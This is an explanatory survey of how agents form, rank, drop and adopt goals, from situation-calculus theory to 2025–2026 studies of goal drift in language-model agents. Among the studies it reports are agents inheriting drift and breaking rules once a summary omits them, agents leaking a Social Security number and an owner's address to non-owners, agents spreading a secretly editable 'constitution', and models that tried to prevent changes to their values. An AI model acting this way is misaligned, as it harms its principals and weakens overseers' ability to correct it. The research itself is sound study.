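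These states don't explain where a replacement goal comes from. Goal-driven autonomy is an agent design that adds a four-step loop for forming one. The agent notices a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes, looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and then chooses between the new goal and its existing ones. Suppose Ana's assistant expects a reply from Ben's assistant within an hour and gets none. If it thinks the invitation went to an old address, it forms the goal of finding the current one. If it thinks Ben hasn't decided yet, it may form the goal of sending a reminder at noon. In either case, it then has to decide whether to pursue the new goal before booking a room.

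The agent's later steps depend on explaining the problem correctly. If the address is wrong, for example, sending a reminder won't help. The explanation is likely to be harder to get right when the cause lies in another agent's goals, which the agent can't observe directly.

### Ranked goals

Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance developed a precise method for the last step of the loop, choosing among goals. De Giacomo and Lespérance (2020), in *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, base their theory of how agents change goals when they talk to one another on this method. The agent keeps a ranked list of goals, which may conflict with one another or be impossible. From this list it derives its chosen goals, the ones it pursues, which must be consistent with each other and with what it knows.

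To find them, the agent starts with *K*, the set of futures that its knowledge leaves open, and works down the list. If *G<sub>n</sub>* is the set of futures that satisfy the goal at level *n*, and *C<sub>n</sub>* is what remains after that level, then *C*<sub>0</sub> = *K* and

*C<sub>n</sub>* = *C*<sub>*n*−1</sub> ∩ *G<sub>n</sub>* if the two sets overlap, and otherwise *C<sub>n</sub>* = *C*<sub>*n*−1</sub>

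The agent adds each goal that is compatible with its knowledge and with the higher-ranked goals it has already chosen, and skips the rest.

Suppose Ana's assistant has three goals, in order of priority: to meet Ben today, to meet before noon, and to keep 11:00 free for a report Ana is writing. At 9:30 it hears that Ben is busy until noon, and at 10:00 that his morning is free after all. The table shows which meeting times remain after the assistant considers each goal.

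| Time | Left open by what the assistant has heard | Meet Ben today | Meet before noon | Keep 11:00 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 or no meeting | 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 (skipped) |
| 9:30 | 13:00, 15:00 or no meeting | 13:00, 15:00 | 13:00, 15:00 (skipped) | 13:00, 15:00 |
| 10:00 | 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 or no meeting | 11:00, 13:00, 15:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 (skipped) |

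At 9:30 the assistant stops pursuing a morning meeting and reserves 11:00 for the report, a goal it had been skipping. At 10:00 it goes back to pursuing the morning meeting. Ana doesn't have to repeat her wish for an early meeting, because the assistant kept it on the list.

The news at 10:00 doesn't quite fit the formal theory. The theory models knowledge, which is always true and can only grow, so an agent that knew 11:00 was impossible could never learn otherwise. Ana's assistant only believed a report, and it needs a way to withdraw beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The selection rule works the same way whether the set of possible futures shrinks or grows. Within the formal theory, a skipped goal can also return when the agent drops a higher goal that was blocking it.

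The theory also represents why the agent has each goal. The agent stores each subgoal together with its parent, for instance "meet Ben today and have a room for it". When the agent drops a goal, it removes every entry that implies that goal, so if Ana cancels the meeting, she also drops the goal of having a room. If she drops only the room, she still has the goal of meeting Ben.

Unlike a reward function, a strict ranking can't represent trade-offs. In the example, an early meeting takes priority over the free hour no matter how much Ana needs the time, and it would take priority over ten other lower-ranked goals combined.

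### Guaranteeing that goals stay achievable

Khan and Lespérance ask only that the chosen goals could all come true together. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, set a much higher standard. Their goal management system requires a strategy that achieves all current goals however the environment behaves. It expresses the goals in a temporal logic for finite runs and supports three operations:

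- *Adopt* takes a new goal and a priority. If the system can't guarantee the new goal along with all higher ones, it refuses it. Otherwise it adds the goal and goes through the lower ones in order, keeping each one that it can still guarantee together with those already kept.
- *Drop* removes a goal and calculates a strategy for the rest.
- *Step* carries out the next action of the strategy and records the result.

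De Giacomo and colleagues give an example in which an agent has four ranked goals and receives a new one that ranks just below the first. The system can still guarantee the original second goal, but adding the third would make the set unachievable, so it drops the third and keeps the fourth. The new strategy takes into account what the agent has already done for its older goals, so the agent doesn't have to start them again.

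In this system, dropping a goal removes it from the list permanently. If Ana's assistant dropped the early meeting at 9:30, the goal would not return after the news at 10:00 unless another part of the program submitted it again. De Giacomo and colleagues leave decisions about when to adopt or drop a goal to such a component.

Requiring a guarantee can also make an agent refuse goals that depend on other agents. Ana's assistant treats Ben and his assistant as part of the environment. If they might refuse every slot, Ana's assistant can't guarantee a meeting and would have to refuse her request. Ana could instead ask it to offer Ben all three times and book any he accepts, which is within its control. A designer could also build an assumption about Ben's cooperation into the model of the environment, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption being true.

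The guarantee also requires a lot of computation, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the environment's description and doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. De Giacomo and colleagues tested two implementations on a simulated car that has to visit locations in a fixed order and may get a flat tyre on any trip. One implementation rewrites each goal after every step to express what remains to be done. The other represents goals as automata, simple machines that track progress by moving from state to state, and stores them for reuse. The tests used 5 to 10 locations, with up to 30 goals for each number of locations, and ran on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and a time limit of an hour. The automata version added 105 of the 180 goals, whether each new goal was placed at the top or the bottom of the list. The rewriting version added 96 at the bottom and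 77 at the top. With 5 locations the automata version added 27 of 30 goals, but with 10 it added only 12 before running out of memory.

The system also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its surroundings, which Ana's assistant can't do while Ben's calendar is private. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that existing methods for partial observation could remove this restriction. They also take the goals and their priorities as given.

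### Agents that write their own goals

In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) use a language model to generate new goals. Their agent runs an ordinary belief-desire-intention loop alongside a separate evolution module. When the agent perceives something it can't interpret or use with its current knowledge and goals, the module generates a new goal, revises the agent's reasoning, and writes code for the actions it needs. The agent tries these out in its environment and keeps only the behaviours that work. The process resembles goal-driven autonomy, except that the agent can also acquire abilities its designers never programmed.

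Robol and Giorgini tested a prototype agent in a changing environment that it shared with other agents. It started with a written description of the environment and a minimal set of commands, but no task-specific goals. In preliminary experiments, it found workable goals and produced code to pursue them. They give no success rates, so their results show that the approach is feasible but not how reliable it is. They report that the agent had trouble carrying useful behaviours forward and became less robust as the environment grew more complex. To address these problems, they propose better memory and stricter selection.

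In the older theories, a designer chooses the rules of commitment and the agent applies them. Robol and Giorgini's module may also introduce new policies for selecting intentions, so the agent's rules can change along with its goals. Robol and Giorgini select behaviours that succeed in the environment, but this success doesn't establish that the agent's principal would want those behaviours.

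## Do language-model agents keep the goals they are given?

Suppose Ana's assistant stops asking for a morning slot and the meeting is set for 15:00. If Ana told it that any time will do, it is following an authorised revision of its goal. If it stopped because Ben's assistant kept complaining about early meetings, its goal has drifted, since Ana never approved the change.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a similar ambiguity in a system that reorders a headquarters' priorities. New intelligence may justify the change, or the system may have misread the commander's intent, and the output looks the same in both cases. They find that testers have no agreed criterion for drift. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by fixing the authorised goal in advance and simulating a world in which nearly every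 action serves either that goal or a rival one.

### A trading test for goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. In the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text a model reads, the researchers told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received money and traded. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase favoured one goal over the other.

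The agent also received news of competitors' success, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. None of these was an instruction to change its goal, and none was a good reason to drop it according to the theories of commitment described earlier. If the agent drifted anyway, it then read articles praising its new direction. The most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, honest and harmless, for instance by saying that higher returns would help pension funds.

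Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one without pressure. If the share of the budget that went to the right stocks fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model.

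In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the firm managed $5 billion and then go back to cutting emissions. This tests whether an instrumental goal turns into a terminal one. Drift increased with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, some with a first phase of over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents more often failed to sell their old stocks than bought new ones of the wrong kind.

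A longer first phase puts more text between the agent and its instructions, but also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing the other goal. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone explains little of the drift. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's actions with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these examples, and rose most in the models that had drifted most before.

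Arike and colleagues conclude that drift comes mainly from pattern-matching, in which the agent continues whatever its record shows it doing. They call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. In that test, an agent that copies random strings stops trading altogether, which is scored as drift even though the agent hasn't taken up the rival goal.

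### Inheriting drift from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. They compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a standard one and a "thinking" one that reasons at length before acting. Their drift score is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned budget − misaligned budget) / total budget

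An agent with 70 of its 100 units in aligned stocks and 30 in misaligned ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × (70 − 30)/100 = 0.3. If the agent has invested everything, the score is the misaligned share, so 0 means full adherence and 1 means complete drift. The score depends on the agent's current holdings, so an agent that drifts can return to 0 by selling its misaligned stocks.

The researchers ran each trading experiment with 10 random seeds, which determined the available stocks and the messages. Over 30 steps of pressure to cut emissions, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

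The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each of the other models continue it for 10 steps. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profits, but the record now showed a manager moving into green stocks. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini kept moving into green stocks. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the profit goal. All the models continued the same run, so it's unclear how much the results depend on its details.

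Goal switching gave similar results. Here the agent had to cut emissions until they fell below a threshold, notice this for itself, and then maximise profits. When the newer models did the whole task themselves, they all noticed the change, although Qwen3 and both versions of Claude had trouble following through. When they took over from GPT-4o-mini 10 steps after the change, most drifted. After a 16-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking Gemini consistently got back to a score of 0, and after a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The others typically put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old green ones. In a run it did alone, Qwen3 called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because nobody had told it to sell.

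Menon and colleagues also built an emergency-room test, which they ran with five seeds. The agent orders a queue of patients and must put insured patients first, however ill the others are. Meanwhile, it receives reports of deaths and warnings of bad publicity. The drift score is the number of pairs of patients in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. The newer models again resisted the pressure, except for the standard Gemini and the thinking Claude. They also recovered better after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, and only Qwen3 kept drifting noticeably in the pressure test.

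The researchers think this is mainly because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test that explanation. The models' values may also have contributed, since an agent "drifts" in this test by treating the sickest patients first, which many people would want it to do.

### What a portfolio can't show

An agent's budget split doesn't show why it ended up with the wrong stocks. The agent may have lost track of its goal, known the goal but failed to act on it, as Qwen3 did, or understood the instructions differently. Menon and colleagues tested the last possibility by removing a statement that the budget included money already invested. GPT-5-mini consistently followed the profit goal fully when the prompt included this statement, but often failed to do so without it. Some apparent drift therefore comes from an unclear prompt, although the wording made less difference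 to the other models.

A low drift score is also ambiguous. Arike and colleagues point out that when the goal stays the same, an agent can adhere to it by repeating its first response at every step. A low score could then come from the same repetition that causes drift after a goal switch. To check their score, the researchers asked agents at the end of some runs what goal they were following. The models with the highest drift scores also named the wrong goal most often, which supports the score as a measure of drift. However, an agent may answer by describing what is in its record, and then its answer adds little evidence beyond the score.

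Both studies used only two goals, and the right action was usually obvious. Ana's assistant, by contrast, has to balance an early hour against her errands and Ben's convenience. If it gradually gave more weight to Ben's convenience, she would have trouble noticing, and no simple score would reveal it.

### Handing work over

Inherited drift matters because agents often continue one another's work. A company might use a cheap model for routine steps and a stronger one when the task gets difficult. If it tested the stronger model only on its own, it might find no drift, even though the combined system drifts a lot. Similarly, after Ana's assistant has spent an hour giving in to Ben's, switching to a better model may not help if that model reads the whole exchange and continues from there.

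Many systems pass on a summary of the work instead of the full record, but a summary can leave out the instructions. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of routine work. The software then condensed the history into a summary, and a user asked for something the rule forbade. Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, agents never broke the rule while they could see the full history, but they broke it in 30% of cases once the summary replaced it.

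In a check of 81 of these cases, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 40% of those it left out. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. On five tasks with company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 7% of the time when it worked from its own summary and 53% of the time when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Compliance fell much less for rules against things the models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's personal data.

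Chen deliberately made the summaries short, and longer ones preserved more of the rules. Copying the rule back into the text after every summary eliminated the violations, and so did putting it in the system prompt, which the software left intact. But many of the agents that took over from GPT-4o-mini followed the record even though their system prompt still contained the goal. A safer handover might pass on the original instructions word for word, along with the facts of the case, but leave out the earlier agent's reasoning. Neither study tested this combination.

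### Drift towards a value or a role

Agents drift more easily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another. The code contained comments in favour of breaking the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check for the sake of speed, GPT-5 mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all 10 runs. When the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed, it drifted little.

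GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to drift towards privacy and away from a rule that favoured more useful data, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from a rule that protected privacy. So a model's trained values seem to affect which instructions it keeps, in addition to any tendency to copy its own record.

Some of this may not be drift. Some of the comments were presented as reports of a security review or a warning from the legal department, and a careful employee who read one might well stop and ask whether the rule still applied. The agents' mistake was arguably to accept a revision without checking that it came from someone entitled to make it.

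An agent's role within a team can also pull it away from the overall goal. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a verifier that treats checking as an end in itself and keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, which puts the team through repeated revisions. To correct this, they trained a supervising agent to watch the work and step in when it goes off course. In a team of five roles, an untrained supervisor made results on search tasks worse, while the trained one improved them by 5.34 points. Because the score measures task success, some of the improvement may come from good advice rather than less drift from the goal.

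### When the user changes the goal

An agent also has to change its goal when its principal tells it to. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 315 customer-service tasks in banking, air travel and retail. A simulated customer might ask the agent to unlock a card and then to dispute a charge. The researchers measured three recovery times, counting the turns from the customer's change of goal until the agent acknowledged the new goal, first used a relevant tool, and achieved the goal.

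On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. To count as recovering, an agent only had to acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer to a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher overall task score (69.9% against 59.5%). The models are old, and the test is fairly easy in one respect, because the simulated customers often announced the change explicitly.

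In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), Zou, Miao and colleagues interrupted agents partway through 165 web tasks to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in about 55% of tasks after an added requirement and in just over half after a correction. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption. The comparison runs never included the new information, so they don't show how often the models would have succeeded with the full request from the start.

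*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by saving their work partway through a task and continuing it twice, once with a change and once without. All 17 systems did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.01% to 18.33%. Even the strongest models of autumn 2026 thus have trouble when something changes mid-task.

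These figures are weak evidence about goals in particular, because a revised goal is only one of 12 kinds of change in the test. Most of the others involve changes to code, tools or evidence. The scoring is also strict, so an agent can fail despite producing working code, for instance if it edits a file before checking the current state of the project.

A follow-up experiment on five of the systems better shows why agents struggle. The researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it look up the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Removing the old conversation helped most in four of the five systems, which fits the view that agents get stuck in the pattern of their earlier work. But all three measures together raised the success rate by only 6 to 9 points, so the old conversation can't be the whole explanation.

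### Stability and correction

Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists goal drift may also resist correction. They add that current models could do only limited harm through deception because they cannot hold a goal for long. A more persistent agent with a bad goal would not have this limitation.

In one of their tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. This is an authorised revision, so an agent fails by sticking to its old goal. In another test, the researchers asked for profit in the system prompt and for lower emissions in a user message immediately afterwards. The table compares these results with the earlier test in which models took over a drifting run.

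| Model | Returned to its goal after taking over | Followed the rewritten system prompt | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | always |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | yes | always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | partly | yes | rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | yes | rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | partly | yes | sometimes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | partly | no | rarely |
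| Qwen3-235B | no | no | often |

The two GPT-5 models resisted drift and also accepted the new goal, so stability and correction didn't conflict in this test. Qwen3 did neither, perhaps because it followed its record in each case. The last column was a poor guide to drift, since Qwen3 usually put the system prompt above the user but still inherited GPT-4o-mini's drift.

The last column also shows how a very stable agent could be a nuisance. The GPT-5 models ignored the user's request in every run. Menon and colleagues count this as a success because they treat the system prompt as the authority. But suppose Ana's employer wrote "book meetings as early as possible" in the system prompt, and Ana now asks for the afternoon. She would probably expect her assistant to do as she asks. If Ben made the same request, her assistant should check with Ana first. A drift score can't determine who may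 revise which goals, so a developer has to decide.

These tests also don't address the more serious worry, which is about goals that a model acquired in training. An agent that reliably follows its system prompt has, in effect, a stable goal of doing what the prompt says, so rewriting the prompt doesn't go against that goal. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, but they cite an experiment in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to. To find out whether a model would accept correction of such a goal, researchers would have to try to change the goal itself, probably by retraining the model.

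## When does an agent take on another agent's goal?

An agent can keep its assigned goal and still take on others. In the earlier example, Ana's assistant did this when it started looking for the sales figures Ben needed. Whether this was the right response depends on why it helped and whether Ana would have wanted it to.

### Three motives for adopting a goal

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines goal adoption by its cause. Agent *x* adopts *y*'s goal *p* if *x* comes to have the goal *p* just because *x* believes that *y* has it. In symbols,

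GOAL-ADOPT(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-GOAL(*x*, *p*, BEL(*x*, GOAL(*y*, *p*)))

R-GOAL stands for a goal that *x* has relative to some condition, here its belief about *y*. It works like Cohen and Levesque's relativised commitment, with another agent's goal as the reason. Two agents that happen to want the same thing haven't adopted a goal from each other. Because the definition depends on a belief, an agent can adopt a goal that nobody mentioned, or one that the other agent doesn't have.

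The adopter also needs a motive, and Castelfranchi distinguishes three. In altruistic adoption, which he thinks is rare, the adopter has no further goal of its own. In instrumental adoption, it helps as a means to a private goal, as when a baker feeds his customers to earn a living. In cooperative adoption, the two agents depend on each other to achieve a goal they share. Ana's assistant might have any of these motives for looking for the figures, and its motive affects when it will stop.

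| Kind of adoption | Why Ana's assistant gets the figures | When the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Ben needs them | Ben no longer needs them |
| Instrumental | Ben's assistant will offer 11:00 in return | 11:00 is secure, or no longer on offer |
| Cooperative | Ana and Ben both want to settle a budget, which requires the figures | The budget no longer needs settling |

Castelfranchi concedes that cooperation could count as a special case of instrumental adoption, but he separates them because cheating has different consequences in each. In an exchange, each side wants something different. Once 11:00 is in both calendars, Ana's assistant gains nothing more by sending the figures, so Ben's assistant would be wise to ask for them first. In strict cooperation, an agent that lets its partner down also defeats its own goal. Scheduling usually involves both exchange and strict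 cooperation.

An agent can pursue another's good as a goal of its own. Some people argue that such a goal can't be altruistic because it still belongs to the agent, but *Deontological and Altruistic Guilt Feelings* reports Castelfranchi's reply that an agent's own goals need not be for its own benefit. Every goal-directed system acts on its own internal goals, so whether an agent is selfish depends on the content of those goals.

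However, altruism is less clearly a virtue in an assistant than in a person, who helps strangers with their own time. When Ana's assistant helps Ben, it spends Ana's money and may reveal her information. If it works for her, it should normally adopt Ben's goals only when doing so serves her goals or she would approve.

Castelfranchi also explains why agents need to ask for help. One agent depends on another if it can't achieve its goal alone and the other has the power to achieve it. Ana's assistant can't write in Ben's calendar, so it depends on Ben's assistant. An assistant that wrongly thinks it needs help may make unnecessary concessions. Trust doesn't automatically pass along a chain of agents. Ana may trust her assistant to book meetings, and her assistant may trust Ben's to report his free hours, without Ana trusting Ben's assistant to choose the time.

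### Obligations that compete with desires

Agents also get goals from promises, duties and norms. Castelfranchi treats these goals as adopted because the agent could violate them and needs a motive to comply, whereas an agent has no such choice about a goal that a designer writes into it.

In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg criticise traditional belief-desire-intention models for including either desires or goals but usually not both, which makes it hard to explain how one becomes the other. They propose representing desires, obligations and norms separately from goals. An agent can then have a goal that nobody desires. If Ana's company requires a written agenda for every meeting, her assistant has to write one even though neither Ana nor Ben wants it.

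A promise differs from an ordinary goal because someone else has a stake in it. *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) describes goals as part of an agent's private state and commitments as part of the social state that agents share. If Ana's assistant promises to send Ben the figures by noon, it can later drop its private goal of sending them, but the promise still stands, and Ben's assistant may have planned around it.

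An agent with several sources of goals needs a way to settle conflicts among them. In *The BOID architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed an agent with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. The architecture resolves conflicts between the conclusions these components produce. It also includes feedback loops, so that the agent considers the effects of an action before committing to it.

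Dastani and van der Torre's *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* sorts agents by the order in which their beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires produce output. Suppose Ana wants to meet at 11:00, but her company forbids meetings before noon. If her assistant's obligations come before its desires, the rule excludes 11:00. If desires come first, the assistant books 11:00 despite the rule. An assistant that had already committed to 11:00 when the company announced the rule would keep the booking if its intentions came before its obligations. Beliefs typically override desires, so the assistant doesn't plan a meeting for an hour when it believes Ben is away.

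Ordering whole components is crude for the same reason that strictly ranking goals is. An agent that always puts obligations first would cancel an emergency meeting to respect a rule about quiet mornings, while one that always puts desires first would break any rule its principal disliked. A practical assistant would have to compare particular obligations with particular desires.

### Sixteen responses to a proposal

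An agent can also accept part of a proposal or respond with something new. De Giacomo and Lespérance note that researchers had typically studied agents that received an order and either obeyed it, fitted it to their existing goals or, more recently, refused it. To represent a wider range of responses, they based their model of how agents change goals in conversation partly on the Elementary Pragmatic Model, which psychiatrists developed for family therapy.

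In their example, Fred would like to play cards or watch a film. Barney suggests watching a film or having tea in the garden. The only other possibility is going out. Let *A* be the set of options Fred wants and *B* the set Barney proposes. The two sets divide the options into four regions of a Venn diagram:

- in both *A* and *B*: the film
- in *A* only: cards
- in *B* only: tea
- in neither: going out

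Fred keeps or discards each of the four regions independently, so he has 16 possible responses. De Giacomo and Lespérance call these relational styles. The table shows five of them.

| Fred's style | Film (both) | Cards (Fred only) | Tea (Barney only) | Going out (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only what they share | keeps | discards | discards | discards |
| Maintains his own wishes | keeps | keeps | discards | discards |
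| Takes over Barney's wishes | keeps | discards | keeps | discards |
| Accepts both sets of wishes | keeps | keeps | keeps | discards |
| Accepts only what neither proposed | discards | discards | discards | keeps |

In the last row, Fred goes out, although neither he nor Barney suggested it. With a contrary style, Fred rejects everything Barney proposes, including the film Fred himself had wanted, which leaves him with cards or going out.

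De Giacomo and Lespérance build these styles into the theory of ranked goals described earlier. Fred's goal of cards or a film serves a broader goal of doing some activity. When Barney makes his proposal, Fred adopts the combination that his style produces. It becomes a subgoal of the most specific broader goal that is compatible with the proposal, at the same priority as his original goal. He drops the original goal unless his style only keeps or narrows it. The usual selection rule then determines whether he pursues the new goal. Under this procedure, Fred goes out instead of giving up on the afternoon because he still wants to do something after rejecting three activities.

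Suppose Ana's assistant would accept 11:00 or 13:00 and Ben's proposes 13:00 or 15:00. If Ana's assistant accepts only the times they share, the meeting is at 13:00. If the broader goal is to settle a budget and her assistant accepts only options that neither proposed, it might arrange an exchange of emails instead of a meeting. Ana might welcome that as a suggestion, but she probably wouldn't want her assistant to go ahead without asking. De Giacomo and Lespérance agree that such behaviour would be odd in a virtual assistant, but they have in mind companions and game characters, which they would like to behave more like ordinary people.

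The model describes possible responses but not which of them are rational. Fred can respond in any of the 16 ways whether Barney is an old friend or a stranger, and whether or not Barney has a good reason for wanting tea. The model also leaves out how strongly each person prefers an option. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave trust, norms and the choice of style to future work, and they had not yet tested whether the model is useful in an application.

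Its psychological basis also needs scrutiny. De Giacomo and Lespérance cite experiments in which people used all 16 styles, most often maintaining their own wishes or accepting only what was shared. But Piero De Giacomo, who helped develop the psychological model, wrote or co-wrote the works they cite for this. (He is not the Giuseppe De Giacomo who co-wrote the 2020 paper.) The use of all 16 styles is also limited evidence for the model. When each region contains one option, as in Fred's case, there are exactly 16 sets of options he could end up with, and each corresponds to one style, so any answer he gave would fit the model. How often people use each style is a more substantial claim, but it would be more convincing if independent researchers had confirmed it.

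### From whom do language-model agents accept goals?

How an agent should treat a request depends partly on what kind of agent it is. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, distinguish adoption by objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object such as a tool takes on its user's goal. An agent that already serves others has to consider its relationship to them. An autonomous agent has its own motives, so others have to persuade it or negotiate with it. Ana wants her assistant to remember whom it serves, but language-model agents sometimes behave more like tools, taking on the goals of whoever uses them.

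In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this over two weeks in February 2026. They ran agents based on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to a chat server, and they could run commands on their own machines. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Twenty researchers, most of them non-owners, talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

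The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful, even when the owner gained nothing. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, after he said he was short of time. The agents refused some requests, such as one to forge an email's sender, but they tended to judge requests by how they looked. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A third was suspicious of a non-owner who wanted to meet its owner and refused to arrange the meeting, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

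Social pressure also worked. One agent had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate, the agent kept offering more. It removed names from its memory and eventually agreed to leave the server, though it refused to delete its memory file entirely. After more than an hour of this, its owner told it that the server was its own, and it immediately agreed to stay. The agent gave its owner's word more weight, but this protected it only once the owner stepped in, which is a serious limitation because assistants are most useful when their owners aren't watching.

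Shapira and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom else it affects and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. They also suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made the pressure more effective. In Castelfranchi's terms, these agents readily adopted other people's goals, but often without a motive from their owner's goals.

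The study doesn't show how often such failures occur, because the researchers were looking for examples, not estimating rates. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to the agents. Following it would probably have prevented many of the failures. But Ana's assistant has to read messages from Ben's assistant to do its job, so restricting access wouldn't settle which of Ben's requests it should accept.

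Agents in the study also influenced one another. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When they later discussed the request in a shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira announced that it would stop complying with such requests from her. Mira had asked their owner for guidance but didn't wait for an answer. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it's unclear whether the policy would have lasted.

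The advice made Mira more careful, but bad rules can spread the same way. A non-owner persuaded another agent to follow a "constitution" that he could secretly edit, and the agent shared the document with other agents unprompted. Shapira and colleagues question whether agents should have this much influence on one another's policies, and ask whether an owner should have to approve such changes.

### Following the majority

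Mira may have changed its policy because Doug had a good argument, or simply because another agent disagreed. Conformity experiments try to isolate the effect of disagreement by placing a model among peers that are wrong.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models nine sets of questions with one correct answer each. Each model also saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. When the peers were unlabelled, models switched from the answer they had given alone to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time.

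They then told the model it belonged to a group and labelled the peers as members of that group or another. The groups were AI systems and humans, different model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green". In some trials they added one peer who gave the correct answer. The table gives the average rate of conformity across the three kinds of group.

| Who gave the wrong answer | No correct peer | Correct peer from the model's group | Correct peer from the other group |
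|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Models conformed more to their own group and less to the other group, even when the groups were meaningless. A model in Group Blue followed a Green majority 4.2% of the time. The exception was a human majority, which models followed 11.8% of the time, a rate not significantly different from that for unlabelled peers.

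The group effect is much stronger in people. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, people conformed 32% of the time without group labels, 58% with their own group and 8% with another group. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one correct peer reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but a correct peer from the other group made the models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. A company that adds a different vendor's model to a team as a critic might therefore get less benefit than it expects.

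The effects were much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the average differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Many current agents reason before they act, so the figures in the table probably overstate the problem for them.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced a benchmark for conformity among agents. Larger models conformed less in its experiments, according to *CONCAT* (2026). *CONCAT* also objects that such experiments mostly show models a unanimous group or a scripted opposition, whereas agents in a real team may give many different answers, some right and some wrong.

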